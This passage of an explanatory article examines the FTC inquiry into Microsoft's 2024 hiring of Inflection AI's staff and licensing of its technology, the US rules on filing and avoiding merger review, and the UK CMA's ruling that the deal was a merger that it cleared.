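# The FTC inquiry into Microsoft's 2024 hiring of Inflection AI's staff

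## What Microsoft agreed with Inflection and its staff in March 2024

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the three founders of the American AI start-up Inflection AI. Almost all of the company's roughly 70 employees went with them. Microsoft did not buy Inflection, but according to press reports it paid the company about $650 million for a licence to its technology and a promise not to sue over the hiring. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law alongside the Department of Justice, later asked whether the companies had structured the deal this way to avoid the scrutiny a purchase would have brought. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also examined the deal. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection and its entry* (2024), is the most detailed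 public account of the terms, although the CMA blacked out the sums and many of the reasons.

### Inflection before the deal

Suleyman, Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 to make AI products for consumers. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Simonyan had led the development of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Hoffman was a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. He had also been a Microsoft director since 2017, according to his biography in Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, so he sat on the boards of both companies when they negotiated.

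Inflection trained its own foundation models, which are AI models trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. The most recent was Inflection-2.5. The company used these models to build Pi, a free chatbot released in May 2023. Inflection promoted Pi as a companion and sounding board with good "emotional intelligence", and the CMA found its general accuracy broadly comparable to that of many competitors. In March 2024 Inflection said Pi had more than 1 million daily users, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*.

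Inflection's first major funding round had raised $225 million from Greylock, the hedge fund Dragoneer and others. Its second, in June 2023, raised $1.3 billion in cash and cloud credit and valued the company at $4 billion. Microsoft took part in both rounds and also gave Inflection a line of credit. The other backers of the second round included the chip maker Nvidia, Bill Gates, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Hoffman.

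Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) reported that Suleyman conceded Inflection had not found an effective business model. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for further model development because Pi had too few users. Costs were also rising. In Next Big Idea Club's *Microsoft, Google, and Beyond*, Gary Rivlin, who wrote a book about the start-up, estimates that in early 2024 it needed another $2 billion for the next 12 months alone. Hoffman and Suleyman had already discussed the company's uncertain future in the fall of 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inside Startup Inflection AI’s 2024 Decision to Join Microsoft* (2025).

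### Hiring in place of buying

A start-up in this position would often sell itself to a larger company, and a sale of this size would ordinarily lead to merger review, in which a competition authority examines whether a deal would harm competition. The concern is that a buyer may remove a rival that had kept prices down or quality up. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires the parties to large acquisitions of stock or assets to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before closing. They must then wait 30 days while the agencies look for possible antitrust violations, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024). For 2024, the FTC set the minimum deal value that may require a filing at $119.5 million, effective 6 March (JD Supra, 2024), less than two weeks before Microsoft's announcement.

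Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a reverse acqui-hire, in which the buyer hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. In an ordinary acqui-hire, which technology companies have long used, the buyer acquires a small firm mainly for its staff, so the usual merger rules apply. Officials and journalists often use "acqui-hire" loosely for both.

### The five agreements

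The CMA lists five arrangements. In the first, Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees. The CMA withheld the exact numbers but states that the "vast majority" accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Each employee who accepted ended their contract with Inflection and signed a new one with Microsoft; the companies did not transfer the contracts as a block. No offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and Microsoft says some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere.

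Microsoft also licensed all the intellectual property that Inflection then had for developing foundation models and chatbots. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still use the technology and license it to others. Press reports described the licence as a right to offer Inflection's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but Microsoft told the CMA that the purpose was to let the new recruits use what they knew without the risk of litigation. A Microsoft source had given a similar reason to The Information, a technology news site. In a passage that the technology writer Siegler quotes in *This is Expensive Coffee*, the source said the licence would protect Microsoft from suits by Inflection's investors even if it never used the software. On that account, the licence fee, which was the largest payment in the deal, was at least partly for protection against lawsuits over the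 hiring.

Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft for soliciting and employing the staff, in return for a separate payment.

The remaining two agreements helped Inflection keep operating. Microsoft increased Inflection's existing line of credit and removed restrictions on how the company could spend it. Microsoft also promised transition services, under which a team of the people it had just hired would give Inflection engineering and technical support for a limited period. Inflection needed the help because the people who had built its systems now worked for Microsoft, and its new employees had to learn from them.

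Microsoft also acquired access to computing clusters, according to the CMA, which redacted the terms. This access is not among the five agreements. Inflection had been building one of the larger clusters in the industry, with around 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips by Suleyman's count. With far fewer staff, it no longer needed so much capacity and sought a partial refund from its cloud provider, CoreWeave, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Scooping Up Most of*.

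Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent dated 1 March 2024, which the CMA cites for commitments the two companies made to keep the team together. Papers for Microsoft's board followed on 12 March and set out the waiver among other terms. Inflection and its shareholders had to agree to the waiver before Microsoft would make the job offers or enter into the other agreements. Microsoft announced the hiring on 19 March, and Suleyman explained the deal to Inflection's staff the same day. Each employee decided individually whether to move, but Microsoft had first agreed with Inflection that it could approach all of them.

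Hoffman was a director of both companies, which created a potential conflict of interest in approving the deal. Microsoft says in its proxy statement that he did not take part in the parts of board or committee meetings that reviewed and approved the transaction. Greylock's affiliates and a company called Reprogrammed Interchange, whose shares he might be deemed to own beneficially, each held less than 10% of Inflection. In that passage, Microsoft describes the agreement only as a non-exclusive licence and does not mention the hiring.

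### The money and the investors

Jessica Lessin, Natasha Mascarenhas and Aaron Holmes first published the figures for the deal in The Information on 21 March 2024. Citing a person involved in the transaction, they put Microsoft's payment at about $650 million, made up of $620 million for the licence and about $30 million for the waiver. They also reported that Microsoft had renegotiated a $140 million line of credit. Reuters and Bloomberg published the $650 million total within hours, each citing its own source, and Reuters' source added that Microsoft was paying in cash.

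A few days later the companies confirmed the $620 million, according to Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*. The article put the waiver slightly higher, at $33 million. Its estimate of more than $1 billion comes from an anonymous source who also counted the pay packages of Suleyman and the other recruits. Neither company disclosed those packages, so the estimate is much less well supported than the licence figure.

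Inflection used the licence fee to repay its investors. According to The Information, those in the $225 million round were to receive 1.5 times what they had put in, and those in the $1.3 billion round 1.1 times. Fast Company's source gave the same multiples. Repaying both rounds in full at those rates would take about $1.77 billion, far more than Microsoft paid. The second round may explain part of the gap, because some of it had arrived as cloud credit and Inflection probably still had most of the rest and could return it. Fast Company also saw an internal document in which Inflection expected to spend $380 million on buying back shares. That is close to the $337.5 million needed to repay the first round at the reported multiple, and Reuters' source mentioned the 1.5 multiple only for Greylock, Dragoneer and "some other investors". The fee therefore probably went largely to the early backers,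 but it is less clear how the later ones were repaid.

Accounts also differ on whether the investors gave up their shares. Bloomberg's source said they would remain shareholders and keep any future gains, which is hard to reconcile with a buyback as large as the one Fast Company described. Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that all the investors would have "a good outcome today" and that he expected "good future upside". But their return was modest for a company valued at $4 billion nine months earlier.

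Microsoft's reported payment was more than five times the $119.5 million notification threshold, and the licence fee alone would have been well above it. But the HSR Act applies to acquisitions of stock or assets, and it is a separate legal question whether a non-exclusive licence combined with a mass hiring counts as such an acquisition.

### The reasons each side gave

Microsoft presented the hiring as a way to speed up work on its consumer products. Nadella (2024) described the new division to employees in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*. He wrote that it would focus on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and on other consumer AI products and research. He put the existing Copilot, Bing and Edge teams under Suleyman and called the arrivals an "infusion of new talent". He did not mention the licence or any payment.

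Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option because it would have produced no material synergies. It said it had already built and invested in Copilot, so it had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. This is a plausible commercial reason, but it is also what one would expect from a company arguing that it had not carried out a merger. The Information had reported at the outset that Microsoft did not want the deal to look like an acquisition. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's internal documents supported its stated rationale only "to an extent". Some of them pointed to additional motives, which the CMA redacted.

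The parties attributed Inflection's decision to money and scale. One party, whose name the CMA withheld, described difficulties in keeping the models and Pi at the standard needed to compete with the leading developers. At Microsoft, the team could keep working on consumer AI with the money it needed, while the remaining company turned to business customers. Inflection had considered selling to businesses before the deal. The CMA also had evidence that Suleyman's own wishes contributed to the decision, but it redacted what he wanted. The CMA found the evidence as a whole broadly consistent with the main reasons the parties gave.

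### What Inflection kept

Inflection still owned its models, other intellectual property and Pi, and it could license the technology to anyone. Microsoft told the CMA that none of the agreements transferred Pi's users or their data, and that it had no plan to move those users to its own products. Hoffman stayed on Inflection's board. Sean White, formerly Mozilla's chief research and development officer, became chief executive.

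On the day of the deal, Inflection AI announced its change of direction in *The new Inflection* (2024). It planned to "lean into" its AI studio, which would build and adapt models for commercial customers. It would offer Inflection-2.5 on Azure first and on other cloud services later, and it promised no immediate changes to Pi. Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that Inflection was going to be "a shell of its former self".

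White had to rebuild the company almost from nothing. Inflection announced a new management team in May 2024. In August it said it would limit free users' messages to Pi to reduce the load on its computing resources while it developed its business products. In October it opened its models to outside developers and offered a version for large companies. In the press release, it described itself as "refounded" under White. A year after the deal, he was still steering it towards practical business uses and away from the pursuit of superintelligence, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025).

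## The FTC inquiry, the law it turned on and its outcome

Less than three months after Microsoft announced the hiring, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating it. The story appeared on the evening of 5 June 2024, according to GeekWire, and other outlets followed within hours.

### The subpoenas and the companies' replies

The Journal's article, much of which Siegler quotes in *Microsoft?*, reported that the FTC had recently sent Microsoft and Inflection civil subpoenas, which are binding demands for evidence. The agency wanted documents going back about two years, most of Inflection's existence, and information on how and why the companies had negotiated their partnership. It was trying to establish whether Microsoft had crafted a deal that would give it control of Inflection while avoiding FTC review.

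The Journal relied on a person familiar with the matter and on records its reporters had seen, but the unnamed person was its only source for what the FTC was trying to establish. Fung's report for CNN, *As AI booms, Microsoft’s deal with a startup comes under federal investigation*, also cited an unnamed source, and said the FTC was asking whether Microsoft had made an acquisition and failed to disclose it. This gives the Journal's account some support, although both outlets may have spoken to the same person. The FTC declined to comment to CNN.

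Microsoft did not deny the inquiry. It told GeekWire that the agreements had let it recruit people who could speed up work on Copilot, while Inflection carried on its independent business. It said it took its reporting duties under the HSR Act seriously and was "confident that we have complied". Ted Shelton, Inflection's new chief operating officer, told the Journal he was not aware of an investigation. He called Inflection "a wholly independent company" and said Microsoft had no investment in it. Microsoft had put money into both of Inflection's funding rounds, so Shelton can have been right about the investment only if Microsoft had since given up its shares.

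Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, had already voiced concern that companies such as Microsoft and Google could dominate AI applications, including chatbots and coding tools, according to Candid.Technology's summary of the Journal's report. In January 2025 she said in an FTC press release that partnerships with big technology firms can "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs", a category that includes skilled engineers.

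### How the HSR test applies

The HSR Act covers certain deals in which one party acquires, "directly or indirectly, any voting securities or assets" of another. According to FTC staff, the deal must meet a size test and, in some cases, the parties must too. Some deals that meet both tests are still exempt.

Microsoft's reported payment of $650 million easily met the deal-size test. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains that the size of the parties stops mattering above a higher threshold, which the statute sets at $200 million before annual adjustment. The adjusted threshold was $478 million in 2024, so only the deal's size would have counted here.

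A deal's price does not by itself determine whether companies must report it. An FTC study published in 2021 counted 616 non-reportable transactions by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft between 2010 and 2019, and 94 of them exceeded the size threshold. Press accounts sometimes mention only the price, as when Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's Not-Acquisition of Inflection Draws Antitrust Concerns* said that companies must report any merger or acquisition worth $119.5 million or more.

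The price of a deal matters only if the buyer acquires stock or assets. Microsoft bought no Inflection shares in the March deal, so the remaining question is whether it acquired assets.

The FTC's Premerger Notification Office, which administers the filing rules, treats an exclusive licence as the transfer of an asset, even if the licence is limited to one territory, one use or a set period. However, to count as exclusive, the licence must exclude the owner as well as everyone else, according to an informal interpretation published by the FTC. In another, FTC staff explained that a licence is non-exclusive if the owner can still make the licensed products, even if it does not intend to.

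A non-exclusive licence is not an asset for HSR purposes, however much the buyer pays for it. A letter in the FTC's files describes a buyer that was to pay about $15 million for exclusive rights, "sole licenses" and a small inventory. Its management left the sole licences out of the valuation because they were non-exclusive, which brought the value below the $15 million filing threshold then in force.

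HSF Kramer notes that the Act also does not cover hiring people, even key personnel. A company does not own its employees, who can resign and work elsewhere.

Under these rules, most of the Inflection agreements did not involve an asset. Microsoft's licence was non-exclusive, the staff were not an asset, and Microsoft provided the transition services to Inflection. The CMA redacted the terms of the access to computing clusters, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft took over anything that would count as an asset, or what it was worth. Apart from that uncertainty, the agreements at face value did not require a filing.

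### The rule against avoidance

*Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), 16 CFR 801.90, requires the agencies, including the FTC, to disregard any transaction or device that the parties used "for the purpose of avoiding" their obligations under the Act. The agencies then apply the Act to the substance of what the parties did.

FTC staff describe the inquiry into purpose as a "but for" test of whether the parties would have chosen the same form of transaction if they had not had to file and wait. A legitimate business reason does not justify the structure if the benefit comes from skipping or delaying the filing. But a structure chosen for a tax saving unrelated to the filing is not an avoidance device.

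Intending to avoid review is not a violation by itself, though. The FTC explained in a post on its case against Canon and Toshiba that the substance of the deal must also be reportable. An investor who deliberately buys just under the threshold to escape review has broken no rule, because the purchase is in substance what it appears to be.

The Canon case shows what the agencies do pursue. In March 2016 Toshiba was in financial trouble and needed to book the sale of its medical subsidiary before its financial year ended on the 31st, which left no time for merger review. It created a holding company, which bought all the subsidiary's voting shares for $900. Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options to acquire the business. Formally, neither purchase was reportable. Canon filed for review afterwards and exercised the options in December, once it had clearance. The agencies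 argued that Toshiba had really sold the subsidiary to Canon in March, because Toshiba already had its money and the holding company would neither gain nor lose from the subsidiary's performance. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle.

Earlier cases followed a similar pattern. In the 1980s several investors arranged for investment banks to buy shares that they could later take over, and the agencies treated the banks as the investors' agents. The British construction company Beazer used a partnership with two financial institutions to build a stake in Koppers, an American chemical and construction company. Beazer paid a $760,000 penalty in 1992.

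In all of these cases the buyer ended up with shares whose purchase it would ordinarily have had to report, whereas Microsoft never took over Inflection's shares. HSF Kramer identifies several warning signs in the precedents, such as a hidden agent, full payment before clearance, and ownership that shifts once the agencies have approved the deal. It finds none in reverse acqui-hires as a class, but makes an exception for a licence that is non-exclusive in name only, for instance because the licensor dissolves soon after granting it.

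### Penalties and the Clayton Act

In 2024 the maximum civil penalty for breaking the HSR Act was $51,744 a day. If Microsoft had completed a reportable acquisition on 19 March without filing, and the violation had lasted until the Journal's report on 5 June, the maximum penalty for those 78 days would have been about $4 million, or about 0.6% of what Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection. The maximum would have kept growing for as long as the violation lasted, but it would still have been minor for a company of Microsoft's size.

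A court order could have been more serious for Microsoft. According to the Journal, the FTC could have asked a court to suspend the transaction while the agency investigated its effect on competition. It is not obvious how a court would suspend a mass hiring after the staff had started work.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act also prohibits acquisitions of stock or assets that may substantially lessen competition, and the agencies can enforce it against deals that the parties did not have to report. The law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* distinguishes the concern that companies use deals like Microsoft's to avoid notification from the concern that they use them to remove young competitors. Evidence for one does not establish the other, since Microsoft could have owed a filing even if the deal did not harm competition.

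To win under Section 7, the FTC would have had to prove that Microsoft had acquired stock or assets and that the acquisition was likely to harm competition. A court would not have had to follow the Premerger Notification Office's view of what counts as an asset.

### Whether Microsoft evaded review

One argument that the deal was evasion is that Microsoft left little of value at Inflection. It obtained almost all of the staff and the use of the technology they had built, and its payment let Inflection return money to investors, much as a sale would have. Unlike in ordinary recruitment, the two companies agreed on the arrangement before Microsoft made the job offers. The Information had also reported that Microsoft did not want the deal to look like an acquisition. If that was because it wanted to avoid a filing, the "but for" test is met. In a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department,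 Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) argued that the agencies should not let technology companies use such deals to avoid the usual reviews.

Defenders of the deal can accept much of this and still deny that Microsoft had to file. If the FTC looked past the deal's form, it would still find people who had changed employer and a licence to technology that Inflection kept. Neither is reportable, so the avoidance rule has nothing to apply to. Microsoft also gave commercial reasons for not buying the company, saying that it already had Copilot and did not want Pi. HSF Kramer points out that companies have no duty to choose the structure that triggers a filing. Taxpayers likewise have no duty to arrange their affairs to owe more tax.

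The critics' best answer is that the licence and the hiring have to be considered together. Warren and Blumenthal made this point about a later deal, in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip maker Groq and hired its key staff. They argued that losing those staff made the technology less valuable to any other licensee. The argument is stronger for Inflection, which lost nearly all its staff. Microsoft's own explanation also helps the critics. If it wanted the licence mainly so that its recruits could work without the risk of litigation, much of the $620 million in effect paid for the team. The UK authority, applying a different statute, described the deal as "the acquisition by Microsoft Corporation of certain assets", as quoted in Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft’s Inflection AI Staff Hiring*.

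A licence does not become exclusive because other customers lose interest in it. Under the FTC staff's interpretation, exclusivity depends on whether the owner can use the technology, and Inflection went on to offer its models to businesses. HSF Kramer's exception does not fit because Inflection did not dissolve. Even if the fee was really payment for a team, the FTC's established practice does not treat a team as an asset.

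Under that practice, the defence has the stronger argument about whether the deal was reportable. But the practice could change. FTC staff once advised that a special dividend paid before a sale could never be an avoidance device, then withdrew the advice and wrote that no feature of a deal is automatically justified. To win, the FTC would probably have needed internal documents showing that the companies chose the structure to escape review. The subpoenas could have produced these. The FTC would also have had to convince a court that a workforce, together with the right to use what it had built, amounts to a business that Microsoft acquired. There was little precedent on this point. In early 2026, the law firm Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* found only limited public guidance or litigation on such deals in AI.

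### What became of the inquiry

The FTC's next major publication on AI deals was a staff study issued in January 2025, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024, two months before the Inflection deal, the FTC had ordered the five companies to provide information. Staff mention the Inflection deal only in passing, as one of several recent deals in which a large company hired a start-up's experts and licensed its technology, and note that Inflection's former chief executive now ran Microsoft AI. They also state that the study does not assess whether anyone broke the law.

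By then the FTC had opened a much broader investigation of Microsoft. *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024), a Bloomberg story that Fortune published that November, reported that the agency was examining the company's cloud computing and software licensing businesses, among others. ProPublica, also citing unnamed sources, reported that one key interest was how Microsoft packages Office with security and cloud services.

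The investigation continued after the change of administration. *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reported in March 2025 that staff were still meeting companies under the new chair, Andrew Ferguson. Bloomberg had seen the FTC's demand for information, which went back as far as 2016. About a third of the questions concerned AI. The FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft had cut its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI, and it had also been investigating whether the companies had structured that investment as a partnership to avoid merger review. The suspicion about the Inflection deal was similar, but the article does not mention Inflection.

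In February 2026, the FTC was still gathering evidence. It had sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). In October, Woollacott's *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (2026) reported that technology leaders across the United States were calling on regulators to step in over Microsoft's licensing fees.

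As far as public reports show, by early December 2026 the FTC had filed no complaint over the Inflection deal, obtained no penalty or settlement, and issued no closing statement. It may have dropped the inquiry, left it dormant or absorbed it into the wider investigation. The agency can end an investigation without announcing it and can take years to bring a case, so its silence does not amount to clearance. It sued Canon and Toshiba more than three years after their transaction, and Beazer almost five years after Beazer began buying Koppers shares, while the Inflection deal was two years and nine months old in December 2026.

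## The UK ruling that the deal was a merger, and the other European reviews

The CMA is the only authority known to have completed a review of the Inflection deal's effects on competition. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft's hiring of the staff and the related agreements together amounted to a merger under UK law, but that the merger had no realistic prospect of substantially reducing competition. The European Commission and the German cartel office also regarded the deal as a merger, but neither could review its effects.

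### From the first questions to the decision

The CMA's mergers intelligence unit, which looks for deals worth investigating, picked this one out quickly. The CMA sent Microsoft its first request for information on 22 March 2024, three days after the announcement. It invited public comments from 24 April to 9 May, according to its case page.

UK law gives the CMA four months after a completed merger becomes public to refer it for an in-depth investigation. The deadline would ordinarily have been around 19 July, but two extensions moved it to 20 September. The parties agreed to the first, of 20 working days. The second covered 9 May to 12 June and followed the parties' failure to comply with notices requiring them to supply information. In a footnote, the CMA describes this failure as "with or without reasonable excuse", a statutory phrase that leaves open whether they had a good reason.

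The CMA formally opened its inquiry on 16 July. It announced the clearance on 4 September and published the full text of its decision on 24 October. The inquiry ended at phase 1, where the CMA asks only whether it "is or may be the case" that a merger has taken place and that it substantially lessens competition. This low standard makes it easier for the CMA to claim jurisdiction and harder for a company to obtain clearance.

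### Whether a team can be an enterprise

The CMA can review a deal that is a "relevant merger situation", meaning that two or more enterprises cease to be distinct and the deal meets a turnover or market-share test. The Enterprise Act 2002 defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". It does not matter which legal entity carries out those activities, so a buyer can acquire an enterprise without buying a company.

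UK merger control does not cover the purchase of "bare assets", such as equipment that a buyer could obtain from anyone. The leading case on this limit is the UK Supreme Court's *Société Coopérative de Production SeaFrance SA v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2015). SeaFrance ran ferries between Dover and Calais until November 2011, then went into liquidation. In July 2012 the parent company of the Channel Tunnel's operator bought nearly all of SeaFrance's assets, including three ships, under an arrangement with a cooperative of former SeaFrance workers. The service resumed in August, and 80% to 90% of its staff had worked for SeaFrance.

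The Court of Appeal held by a majority that the buyers had acquired only the means to build a new business. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, it held that an enterprise can survive after its activities have stopped and that the test is economic continuity.

The UK Supreme Court explained that the rule on bare assets leaves companies free to grow by using resources that once belonged to another business, as long as they do not take control of that business. The CMA therefore asks whether the buyer obtained more than it could have by hiring the people and buying the assets separately on the open market. If so, it asks whether the extra benefit arose because the seller had already used them together.

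Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people through individual offers, with no minimum number of acceptances, and it called such hiring an important part of a free labour market. The CMA replied that how the contracts legally ended and began did not settle whether the deal was a merger, because in economic reality the core of the team had moved. It thought that Microsoft's willingness to hire each person regardless of whether the others accepted was consistent with strong competition for AI staff.

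The history of the SeaFrance case gives Microsoft's argument some support. The Competition Appeal Tribunal initially doubted that the ferry buyers had acquired an enterprise, because it saw no evidence that the employees had been part of a transfer; they might have lost their jobs and later found similar ones. But the tribunal thought it might be significant that SeaFrance's parent had promised new employers up to €25,000 for each worker they took on. In the Inflection deal, the waiver that preceded the job offers and the two companies' commitments to keep the team together are comparable evidence of an arranged move.

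The CMA's most far-reaching finding was that acquiring Inflection's core team and its know-how "would be sufficient in itself" to count as acquiring an enterprise. Its guidance already allowed that employees and their know-how could be an enterprise if they enabled a particular business activity to continue. The CMA reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete, so existing intellectual property is unlikely to keep its value unless people with the right expertise continue to develop it. The licence reinforced the finding, which did not depend on the access to computing clusters. Elsewhere the CMA writes more cautiously that a team alone "may" fall within its jurisdiction. Even under that wording, a buyer cannot count on avoiding UK review by leaving out the licence. FTC staff interpret the American filing rules more narrowly.

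Microsoft also denied that any Inflection business had continued under its control. It said the relevant business was Inflection's AI studio, in which Pi demonstrated the technology and sales to companies would eventually pay for it. Microsoft argued that it had not taken over that business model and that its recruits worked on projects centred on Copilot. But an enterprise can be part of a business's activities, and the CMA found that the team had carried on at least Inflection's consumer AI work. It relied on papers for Microsoft's board, Suleyman's remarks to staff on 19 March and internal documents from both companies. It concluded that Microsoft had gained a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", which it could not have assembled through ordinary recruitment. The CMA redacted nearly all the passages it cited on this point, so outsiders cannot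 judge how closely the team's work at Microsoft followed Inflection's plans.

Microsoft's strongest argument was probably that Inflection still owned Pi and its technology and could decide what to do with them. Microsoft repeated this on 30 August, after Inflection had announced its plans for Pi. The CMA does not answer this argument at length, but its view of the team implies an answer. If the people who develop a chatbot are the core of the business, a company that keeps the chatbot but loses those people has lost an important part of its activities. Inflection's need for help from its former engineers supports this. No court examined the CMA's reasoning before the CMA cleared the deal, and the clearance gave Microsoft little reason to challenge that reasoning.

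### The share of supply test and ChatGPT

Inflection's UK turnover was too low for the turnover test, so jurisdiction depended on the share of supply test. A deal meets this test if both enterprises supply the same kind of goods or services and together account for at least 25% of the supply in the UK or a substantial part of it. The deal must also increase their combined share, but the increase can be small.

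The CMA used website visits from UK users in February 2024, the last full month before the deal. The data came from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic, and covered 14 chatbots that Microsoft had selected. Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection together had 60–70% of the visits. The published range for Pi's contribution is 0–5%.

The result depended on counting OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's. ChatGPT alone had 60–70% of the visits, while Microsoft's Copilot had 0–5%. Copilot and Pi together had at most 10%, so without ChatGPT the deal would have failed the test on this measure. The CMA included ChatGPT on the ground that Microsoft's 2019 investment had enabled Microsoft to materially influence OpenAI's policy. Under UK law, material influence is the lowest of three levels of control, but it is enough to make two enterprises cease to be distinct.

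The reasoning in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) supports this step, although the CMA decided in March 2025 that it could not review the partnership. The CMA had opened its inquiry in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. It wanted to know whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI's policy to controlling it. It found that Microsoft had held a high degree of material influence since 2019 but did not have control. There was therefore no new change in control to review, and too much time had passed to examine the one in 2019.

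OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had material influence over it, but Microsoft acknowledged that influence during the inquiry. For this acknowledgement, the CMA cites a Microsoft submission of 7 May 2024, almost four months before the Inflection decision. It also describes its finding as consistent with that decision. The treatment of ChatGPT therefore looks sound under the law as it stood.

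Microsoft also objected to the calculation on the grounds that employees have no market share and that Pi's users had stayed with Inflection, so the deal had added nothing to Microsoft's share. The CMA replied that Pi's traffic just before the deal was the best available measure of the strength of the business that had moved. That reply follows from the CMA's finding on the team, but anyone who rejects the finding would also have to reject adding Pi's share to Microsoft's.

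The data also left out some smaller chatbots and visits made through apps. These gaps matter less for testing a 25% threshold than for measuring an exact market share. On the published ranges, the missing chatbots would have needed at least 1.4 times the combined traffic of the 14 listed ones to bring the total share below 25%.

The UK government has since proposed to narrow the CMA's discretion over such calculations. In a consultation that closed on 31 March 2026, it suggested a closed list of six criteria for measuring shares, including value, cost and price, according to the law firm Willkie. The CMA can now choose any criterion it considers appropriate, but under the proposal it would have to justify a measure such as website visits under one of the six. The government also proposed a closed list for material influence, the basis on which the CMA included ChatGPT.

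### Why the CMA found no harm

The CMA next considered whether losing Inflection as a rival would let Microsoft raise prices or reduce quality and innovation. It compared competition after the deal with competition just before it. It had received no evidence for a different comparison, such as one in which Inflection would have failed anyway, so the clearance did not assume that Inflection was about to collapse. The CMA examined two worldwide markets, one for consumer chatbots and one for foundation models.

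Pi was the tenth most visited of the 14 chatbots in the UK data and was substantially smaller than the ninth. Its traffic hardly grew between January and April 2024, while many competitors' traffic grew materially. The CMA also collected figures on monthly active users but could not calculate market shares from them because it lacked data from several important rivals.

Inflection considered Pi's "emotional intelligence" its main advantage and had invested heavily in it. There was no objective measure of this quality, so the CMA asked other developers for their views. One thought it very important for chatbots, while another expected it to remain "a marginal differentiator, at best" in most uses. Almost none could assess Inflection's ability in this area, partly because some did not know its products. Many said other chatbots had similar abilities, and one named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and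 Character.ai. The CMA concluded that competitors could readily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if consumers came to value them.

Microsoft's internal documents were consistent with the competitors' answers. They rarely mentioned Inflection, although Microsoft regularly monitored other developers. The CMA found no evidence that Microsoft was responding to what Inflection might do next. The documents are probably better evidence than the competitors' answers, because companies write such documents mainly for their own use.

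Inflection had barely begun to compete in foundation models. Its website offered businesses a waiting list, but the CMA found very few internal documents from before the deal about selling to them. Those documents treated the business products as secondary to the personal AI. One potential customer had considered testing Inflection's model but said that rivals were developing faster and could offer comparable qualities, including personality. Another saw nothing that made Inflection stand out. Some companies thought emotional intelligence might be more useful in customer service, which could have helped Inflection. The published evidence from potential customers is limited, but none of it suggests that they saw Inflection as an important alternative to Microsoft or OpenAI.

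### The objection about future competition

Current market share is a poor guide to what a two-year-old start-up might become. If a large company removes a promising rival early, the rival will look small in the data. The CMA accepted much of this, acknowledging that market shares could not fully capture a field in which companies constantly launch new products. It also noted that it could find harm to innovation without showing that Inflection's future products would have succeeded.

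The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, was more concerned. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, it said that Pi's user base had grown substantially in a short time and that Microsoft might have eliminated an innovative new entrant. This is compatible with the CMA's data, since Pi could have grown quickly after its release in May 2023 and then stalled. But the ACM was explaining why it had wanted an investigation, and its chairman, Martijn Snoep, said it remained to be seen whether the deal would have negative consequences.

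The CMA treated Inflection's team as valuable enough to be an enterprise, but found that Inflection did not have strong innovation capabilities compared with its rivals. Both findings can be true despite some tension between them, because a talented team still needs money, computing power and users to threaten a company like Microsoft. Two competitors named the engineers and managers among Inflection's key strengths, though one source, whose name the CMA withheld, said that other teams were as strong.

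The CMA's conclusion is the better supported of the two on the public evidence. Pi had stopped gaining ground before the deal, and Suleyman had conceded that Inflection lacked an effective business model. However, the CMA redacted most of Inflection's product plans, and third parties gave it no evidence on whether Inflection could have become a stronger competitor, so its forecast of how Inflection would have competed is much harder to check than its account of Pi's position in early 2024. The CMA also concentrated on the loss of Inflection as a rival and did not separately assess whether the new team would strengthen Microsoft against other competitors.

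### The referrals to the European Commission

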